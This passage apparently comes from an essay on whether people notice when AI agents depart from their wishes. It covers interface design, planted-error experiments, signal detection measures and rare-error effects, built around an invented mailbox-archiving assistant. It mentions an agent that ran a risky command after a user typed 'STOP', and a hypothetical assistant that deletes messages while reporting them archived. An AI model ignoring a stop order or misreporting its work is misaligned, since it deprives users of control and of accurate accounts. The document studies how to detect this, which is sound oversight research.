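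Anthropic reduces the burden of alarms on the user by having the agent handle most of them. When the check blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. The system stops and turns to the user only after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in total. A false alarm therefore usually requires one more attempt by the agent and no human attention. The user also doesn't hear about most real alarms, which is convenient but means she knows less about what the agent has been trying to do.

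Warnings may fail even when they reach people. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 56% accepted malicious code despite an explicit warning. One conjecture from the comparator model is that a warning that states the mismatch, such as "you agreed to archive, but this command deletes", might work better than a general alert because the reader has less to work out.

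### Pause and undo

A pause button gives the user time to check the work before the agent continues. It should stop the agent completely. In the incident where a user typed "STOP", the agent stopped editing but then ran a risky command to reverse its changes. Participants in the first Microsoft study wanted to return to the step where an error occurred, correct it and continue from there. This would spare them from having to choose between accepting a faulty result and starting again.

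Undo helps when the user notices a mistake late. It is dependable only if the software keeps its own record of the original state, because an agent that misunderstood what it did may also misunderstand how to reverse it. The user can restore an archived message, but some actions have no real undo, such as sending an email that the recipient has read. Deleted messages often stay in a bin for a limited time, so undo may expire before anyone misses them. An interface could state this deadline when it asks for approval, so that the user knows how long she has to check.

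### The archive request from start to finish

The following invented interface combines these parts for the user who wants to archive newsletters more than a year old.

1. *Agreement.* The assistant proposes a plan, and the interface asks the mail service to count the matching messages. It finds 400. The user approves "archive 400 newsletters", with two limits: no deletions and no receipts.
2. *Forecast.* The assistant selects messages by sender and prepares a command. Before running it, the interface looks up which messages it would affect and what it would do to them.
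3. *Comparison.* The interface places the command beside the agreement.

| | Agreed plan | Pending command | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Archive | Delete | No |
| Newsletters over a year old | 400 | 400 | Yes |
| Shop receipts | 0 | 31 | No |
| Total messages | 400 | 431 | No, 31 too many |

4. *Alarm.* The command breaks both limits, so the interface pauses the task. It shows the user the change from "archive" to "delete" and lists the 31 receipts.
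5. *Correction.* She chooses "archive" and removes the receipts from the selection.
6. *Result.* When the assistant has finished, the interface checks the mailbox. The 400 messages have left the inbox and are in the archive, and the bin has gained nothing.
7. *Undo.* The interface keeps a list of the 400 messages so that she can put them back.

The last check would also expose a false report. If the assistant had deleted all 431 messages and reported that it had archived them, the bin would have gained 431 messages and the archive none. The interface should track individual messages as well as totals, because new mail may arrive while the assistant is working.

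Some mismatches reveal more than others. If the user had only a rough idea of the total, 400 give or take 20, then 31 extra messages would be about 1.6 times the expected spread. That is below the threshold of 2 in the earlier examples, so a check on the total alone would not flag the difference. The word "delete" would still be a clear mismatch, because she had agreed to no deletions.

The accuracy of the receipts line depends on what sorts the messages. If the interface relied on the assistant's own labels, it might report 431 newsletters and no receipts. It would need an independent sign, such as an order number in the message, or it could show the user some of the messages. A random sample of 20 from the 431 would give her about a 78% chance of seeing at least one of the 31 receipts. If the assistant had included only three receipts with the 400 newsletters, her chance would be about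 14%. Sampling is therefore a good way to reveal a common mistake, but it would probably miss a few important messages.

The newsletter with her membership records would not appear in the table either. Grouping the messages by sender might help, since she could scan a few dozen names more easily than 400 subject lines and might recognise the organisation.

### When felt control rises and detection does not

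All these features could make the user feel more in control, whether or not they help her catch mistakes. Pagliari and colleagues write that illusions of control are common when people work with automated systems. In one experiment they review, help from a computer increased people's sense of agency even when the researchers had told them that the help had caused their better results.

Pagliari and colleagues suggest that such illusions might keep an operator engaged with the task, but they acknowledge the ethical problem of inducing them. Delegated tasks also raise a practical problem. Someone who edited the plan, watched a few steps and saw a row of green ticks may feel that she has supervised the work thoroughly, even if the plan, the steps and the ticks all came from the same misreading of her request. She then has less reason to check the mailbox itself.

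People can start checking an AI system's work less as they use it, even when they can inspect that work. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), people planned work together with a group of AI agents and could inspect the intermediate results. Many checked carefully at the start but increasingly accepted plausible-looking results in the second half of the session, perhaps because they were tired or in a hurry. Their trust may also have grown. They rated their trust in language models at 3.62 out of 7 beforehand and their trust in this system at 5.54 after using it, but the two ratings concern different things, so they don't directly measure a rise in trust.

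A design can also help people in other ways without making them feel more in control. Long and colleagues gave 16 developers a planning view, a log and a dashboard for supervising several coding agents at once. The developers completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and spent less effort keeping track of the agents, and 14 of the 16 preferred the new tool to their usual set-up. Yet they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. The dashboard made it easier to see which agent was working, waiting or finished, but the developers still had to check the code to see whether the work was right.

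## How to test whether an interface helps people notice

People who used Microsoft's redesigned trace caught no more wrong answers, but felt surer of the ones they accepted. Asking users whether an interface helps is therefore a poor test. It is better to give users an agent whose mistakes the researchers know about and count how many the users find. Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish between how well people think they checked, what they did to check, and whether the checking worked. A good experiment measures all three, because none is a reliable substitute for the others.

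### From the request to the repair

Suppose researchers want to compare two interfaces for the mailbox assistant. One gives a written summary of the assistant's work, and the other shows expected and actual changes side by side.

Each participant records what she wants before the assistant starts. Her written request isn't enough, because it won't mention receipts that she never thought were at risk. The researchers can show her 30 messages from the mailbox and ask her to mark each one "archive", "leave" or "don't mind". Her answers define what counts as a divergence. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends a similar step in ordinary use, so that people form their own view before the agent's recommendation can sway it. In an experiment, however, this step can affect the results, because someone who has just thought about receipts is more likely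 to notice that they have gone. The comparison between interfaces stays fair if both groups do it, but both will probably detect more divergences than they would at home. A further group that skips the step would show how much difference it makes.

The researchers then plant divergences of known type and size:

| Type | Small version | Large version | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread request | Archives 3 receipts as newsletters | Archives 60 receipts | List of archived messages |
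| Departure from the plan | Deletes 3 newsletters | Deletes 60 newsletters | The bin |
| False report | Reports 400 archived, but archived 397 | Reports 400 archived, but archived 340 | Count of archived messages |

An interface can only be tested on whether it helps people notice a divergence if the screen shows some evidence of that divergence. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, separates three requirements: the relevant cues must be accessible, and the person must detect them and interpret them correctly. To check that the cues are accessible, researchers can tell a few people that an error exists and ask them to find it with each interface. Each error should also appear equally often with both interfaces. Some errors are much harder to find than others, as in the programming experiment, so an uneven split could easily make the worse interface look better.

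If one interface gives people more information than another, a difference in detection won't show whether the layout helped. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a design that avoids this problem. Eighty volunteers each approved or denied 12 requests from an agent, using one of four interfaces. Two of the interfaces contained the same facts, but one listed them chronologically and the other organised them around their combined consequences. Any difference between those two groups would come from the arrangement or from chance.

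Some runs must contain no error. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out that a test that scores only the errors people catch would give full marks to someone who rejected everything. It recommends including statements that are surprising but true. In the mailbox experiment, the assistant might correctly archive 1,100 newsletters because one sender wrote every day. Participants do well if they investigate and then accept the result, while undoing it counts as a false alarm.

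The first few runs should be without errors, so that participants have some reason to trust the assistant. The number of clean runs before the first error should then vary unpredictably between participants, so that researchers can see whether detection falls as trust builds. Researchers should report the first error separately, because people who catch one tend to look harder for the next. Even 20 clean runs in a laboratory only weakly approximate months of reliable use.

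For each planted divergence, the researchers measure four things:

1. *Detection.* The participant pauses the task, questions the result or reports a problem that relates to the divergence.
2. *Time to detection.* The clock starts when the evidence first becomes available.
3. *Diagnosis.* She explains what went wrong, as only one of the 12 pilots did in the descent-mode experiment.
4. *Repair.* The mailbox ends up as she wanted, with no new damage.

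Average detection times can mislead if they leave out the people who never noticed. Suppose eight of 20 people find an error with the first interface, each after one minute. With the second, eight find it after one minute and eight more find it after three. The second interface has the slower average, two minutes instead of one, only because more people found the error. Reporting the share of people who had found the error by each minute avoids this problem.

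Researchers can record what participants do without prompting and save their questions until the end, because asking "Did you notice anything wrong?" after every task would reveal what the experiment is about. The questions should start general and finish with a list of altered and unaltered results to choose from, as in the choice-blindness experiment with colour photographs.

### Sensitivity and bias

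An interface may lead people to catch more errors by making errors easier to recognise or just by making people suspicious of everything. Signal detection theory separates these effects. In this theory, every piece of work gives the reviewer some impression of being wrong, and she objects when that impression passes a threshold. A hit is an objection to faulty work, and a false alarm is an objection to sound work.

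sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

bias: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve, so z is 0 for a rate of 50% and about −1.64 for 5%. If d′ is 0, the reviewer can't tell faulty work from sound work. She leans towards approval if c is positive and towards objecting if it is negative.

Two of Anthropic's figures can illustrate the calculation. Testers refused 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands, and users reject 3% of permission prompts in ordinary use. Treating these as the hit and false-alarm rates gives:

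d′ = −1.10 − (−1.88) ≈ 0.8

c = −½ × (−1.10 − 1.88) ≈ 1.5

That would mean low sensitivity and a strong bias towards approval. A reviewer with the same sensitivity and no bias would catch about 65% of dangerous commands but also refuse about 35% of harmless ones. However, the two rates used in this calculation come from different groups of people, and ordinary users may have been right to reject some of the prompts they rejected, so the result is not an estimate of how well anyone reviews commands.

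The next table shows why researchers should report both quantities. In this invented example, two new designs each raise the hit rate from 40% to 60%.

| Interface | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written summary | 40% | 5% | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Summary with a general warning | 60% | 13% | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Expected and actual changes | 60% | 5% | 1.9 | 0.7 |

The warning only makes people more suspicious, while the comparison helps them tell good work from bad. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tested AI models as overseers instead of people, notes that these effects have opposite implications for design. A single accuracy score can't distinguish them. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) likewise argues that AI systems can shift people's thresholds, and so change which errors they make, even when the systems lead to equal performance.

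With only a few planted errors, many participants will catch all of them or none, which makes z infinite. One common correction adds half to the number of hits and one to the number of errors, and treats false alarms likewise. Someone who catches four errors out of four and raises no false alarms in 20 clean runs then gets a hit rate of 4.5 ÷ 5, or 90%, and a d′ of about 3.3. Another standard correction gives 3.1. Researchers should choose a correction before they see the data, and preferably estimate d′ from many runs.

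### When divergences are rare

Suppose an agent departs from its user's wishes in one action out of 200, and she catches 60% of these divergences with a false-alarm rate of 5%. In 20,000 actions:

| | Divergent actions | Correct actions |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 19,900 |
| She objects | 60 | 995 |
| She accepts | 40 | 18,905 |

Only 60 of her 1,055 objections, about 6%, are justified. In an experiment where half the actions were divergent, 92% would be justified if she objected at the same rates. But her rates would probably change. She might start to object less often, like a pilot who gets used to false suspicions.

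People often miss rare items in visual searches. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), the source of these figures, found that detection rates closely followed the logarithm of an item's frequency.

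*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's bias shifted towards answering "absent" by about 1.8 standard deviations, while their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets (d′) showed no reliable change. Smaller studies reported larger shifts in bias, so the true average may be lower. The shift was also larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. An experiment that gives such feedback could therefore exaggerate how many rare errors people miss in ordinary work, where they seldom get feedback.

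Those were searches for objects in pictures, and judging an agent's work may be different. In some classification tasks without feedback, people do the opposite and broaden a category as its members become rarer. A user who rarely sees a serious mistake might start objecting to trivial ones. Researchers could test this by giving different groups the same divergences at different rates, such as one run in two and one run in 50.

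Experts doing their real jobs also miss more when targets are rare. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) describes a study that slipped 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1% of scans showed cancer. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the added scans. Later, six of them read all 100 scans in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six.

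The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, though this difference could be due to chance. By the formulas above, c rose from −0.3 in the laboratory to 0.2 in the clinic, and d′ fell from 1.8 to 1.4. The fall in d′ could also be due to chance, because there were so few scans. Rarity may not explain the whole difference, since the radiologists knew the laboratory scans were part of a study. But knowing this gave them less reason to be careful, because no patient's treatment depended on their answers.

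### Planted errors in live work

Airports already plant errors routinely through threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. If the security officer presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was a test. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 officers at a European airport.

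Officers who caught more projected threats also did better in tests where people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them. Officers whose projected-threat scores were one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing such a test. But officers caught projected threats more often than real ones, perhaps because some of the images looked artificial. The data also contained no usable false-alarm rate, since officers reject many bags for legitimate reasons such as oversized bottles.

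It took about 100 projected threats per officer to reach a reliability of 0.7, a common minimum for telling stronger performers from weaker ones. Reliability runs from 0, where differences between scores are pure chance, to 1, where they are entirely real. A standard formula predicts how it changes with the length of a test:

new reliability = k × r ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Here r is the original reliability and k is the new test length divided by the old. If planted agent errors behaved like the airport's images, a test with four of them would have k = 0.04 and a reliability of about 0.09. Researchers could still use it to compare the average scores of two large groups, but an employer couldn't fairly use it to rank staff.

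Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in AI agents' output and giving reviewers who miss one a break, a change of task or more training. Given the airport figures, a single miss might justify a break, since that takes little time, but it is very weak evidence of a reviewer's ability.

Planted errors can also change what people notice. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched screens of letters for a rare T or O. The researchers added trials that always contained a target and showed the students where it was. When all the added trials contained the same letter, students got better at finding that letter on ordinary trials but no better at finding the other one. If a company planted only wrongful deletions, its staff might likewise get better at catching them but keep missing false reports.

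Planting errors may not be the best use of reviewers' time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen. Telling people immediately when they have caught a test is also risky. Buser and colleagues warn that officers who see threats only as projected images may assume a bag is safe once they learn that it contains no test. An AI user could make the same mistake and treat a real deletion as another test.

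### How many people a study needs

To compare two detection rates, p₁ and p₂, with one planted error per person, researchers can use this approximation:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 keeps the risk of finding a difference where none exists at 5%. The 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding a difference of this size if it is real. If 40% of people notice the error with one interface and 60% with the other:

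7.84 × (0.24 + 0.24) ÷ 0.04 ≈ 95 people per group

Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% would take about 385 people per group. Each of the Microsoft studies had only 12 people, and a study that small can easily miss a useful improvement.

Planting several errors per person reduces the number needed, but not in proportion, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. With m errors each and a correlation of ρ between any two of that person's answers:

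people per group ≈ people needed with one error each × [1 + (m − 1) × ρ] ÷ m

With four errors per participant and a correlation of 0.2, each group needs about 38 people instead of 95. However, more frequent errors also make participants more suspicious. If the study is about unsuspecting users, it may be better to recruit more people and show each of them only one error.

### What ratings, gaze and brain signals can add

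Detection scores show whether people noticed an error, but eye tracking can help explain why they missed it. Becker and colleagues tracked eye movements to separate targets people never looked at from targets they looked at but didn't recognise. Their planted trials reduced the first kind of miss from 17.8% to 12.5% and made no clear difference to the second. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects when targets are rare. If users never look at the row showing that the bin has gained 31 messages, a designer might move it, but moving it won't help if they already look at it and carry on.

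Confidence ratings show whether people know when their checking has failed. Researchers should compare each person's confidence on the errors she caught with her confidence on those she missed, since some people give high ratings to everything. Brain recordings might reveal a reaction to an error, called an error-related potential, even when she doesn't report the error. If researchers planted the error, they would know roughly when to look for this reaction because they know when the evidence appeared on the screen, but they would need eye tracking to tell when she looked at it.

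Agency ratings are easy to collect, but their timing matters. Wolpe and Rowe caution that asking for explicit judgements of agency may bias the experience being measured. In a detection experiment, asking "How much control did you have?" might also make someone wonder what has gone wrong. Researchers could check for this by asking after only some of the runs. Measuring intentional binding avoids the need to ask, but there are doubts about what it measures, and it could cover only the moment between pressing "start" and the assistant's first response, not a ten-minute task.

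### Does felt agency predict detection?

None of the experiments on AI agents described so far measured both felt agency and the detection of planted errors. A study that did could test whether people miss errors because delegated actions don't feel like their own.

Researchers would randomly assign people either to build the assistant's plan themselves or to approve a finished one. Berberian and colleagues' flight experiment suggests that the first group would feel more agency. Both groups would then carry out identical plans with the same interface, the same planted errors and the same error-free runs. People who build their own plan might also learn more about the task. To separate this learning from felt agency, the second group could study the finished plan until they could answer the same questions about it as the first group.

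Participants would rate their agency after starting the task but before any evidence of an error appeared. If they rated it at the end, discovering an error could lower the rating, making it hard to tell whether agency had affected detection.

The analysis could extend the signal detection formulas:

z(chance of objecting) = a + b × error + g × agency + h × error × agency

"Error" is 1 for a run with a planted divergence and 0 for a clean one, and "agency" is the rating minus that person's average. The term b is d′ at average agency, g shows whether agency changes the general readiness to object, and h shows whether it changes d′.

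Suppose someone with average felt agency catches 60% of errors and has a 5% false-alarm rate. If h is −0.3 and g is 0, one extra point of felt agency lowers their hit rate to 48% and leaves their false-alarm rate at 5%, so they are worse at telling good work from bad. If g is −0.3 and h is 0, their hit rate also falls to 48%, but their false-alarm rate falls to about 3%, so they are just as able to tell good work from bad but more willing to approve work.

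A positive h would support the idea that people check results more effectively when the results feel like their own. A negative h would fit the steering experiment, in which people felt more control while the program ignored many of their commands. If both g and h were close to zero in a large study, designers could treat felt agency and detection as separate goals.

Comparing ratings within each person is better than testing whether people who generally report more agency catch more errors. With four planted errors per person, individual detection scores would be so unreliable that the study could miss even a strong correlation across people. The random assignment is also essential, because a rating might predict detection only because both depend on something else, such as how interesting the person found the task.

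### Consent and debriefing

Participants shouldn't know exactly which errors to expect, because the experiment tests whether they notice them. Before they agree to take part, researchers can tell them that the software may make mistakes and that they will learn some details only afterwards. The assistant should work on an invented mailbox or a copy of a real one, so that a missed deletion does no damage.

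Tests during live work need stronger safeguards. In the study by Evans and colleagues, all 14 radiologists gave written consent and the hospital's ethics board approved the plan. The researchers gave the planted scans invented names and numbers and kept the scans out of official records. Radiologists learned that a scan was a test only when they tried to enter a final abnormal report. In a similar test with an AI agent, the software would have to block or reverse every planted error that the user missed, before anyone relied on the result.

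Afterwards, researchers should tell participants which errors they planted, check that nobody still believes a false report, and let people withdraw their data. They should also tell them how many others missed the same errors, since someone who has just approved a dangerous command may feel foolish.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data to evaluate staff. Setting a target for catching planted errors could also encourage people to look for those errors and neglect the rest of the work. Some airports already reward or penalise officers according to their projected-threat scores.

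### When the user's wishes change

Because a change of mind happens in the user, not the assistant, researchers can give the user a reason for one while the assistant is working. For example, she might receive a message asking for her membership number, which is in one of the newsletters she asked the assistant to archive. On other runs, the message would mention a newsletter that isn't in the mailbox, so she would have no reason to change her request.

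The assistant has made no mistake in either case, so these cases have to be scored differently. A hit means she changes the instruction or rescues the newsletter, and a false alarm means she interrupts work she still wants. Researchers would also record whether she acted while the change was still easy to make. An interface that lists the next few messages might help her here, even if it didn't help her detect false reports.

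An invented message gives researchers control, but real changes of mind often have no obvious trigger. To detect these changes, researchers could ask the participant to sort the same 30 messages again at the end, before she sees what the assistant did. If she saw the result first, she might adjust her answers to fit it, as some people did in the choice-blindness experiments. Any message she sorts differently may reflect a change of mind, but some differences will only be inconsistency. To estimate how many, researchers could have another group sort the messages twice with no task in between.
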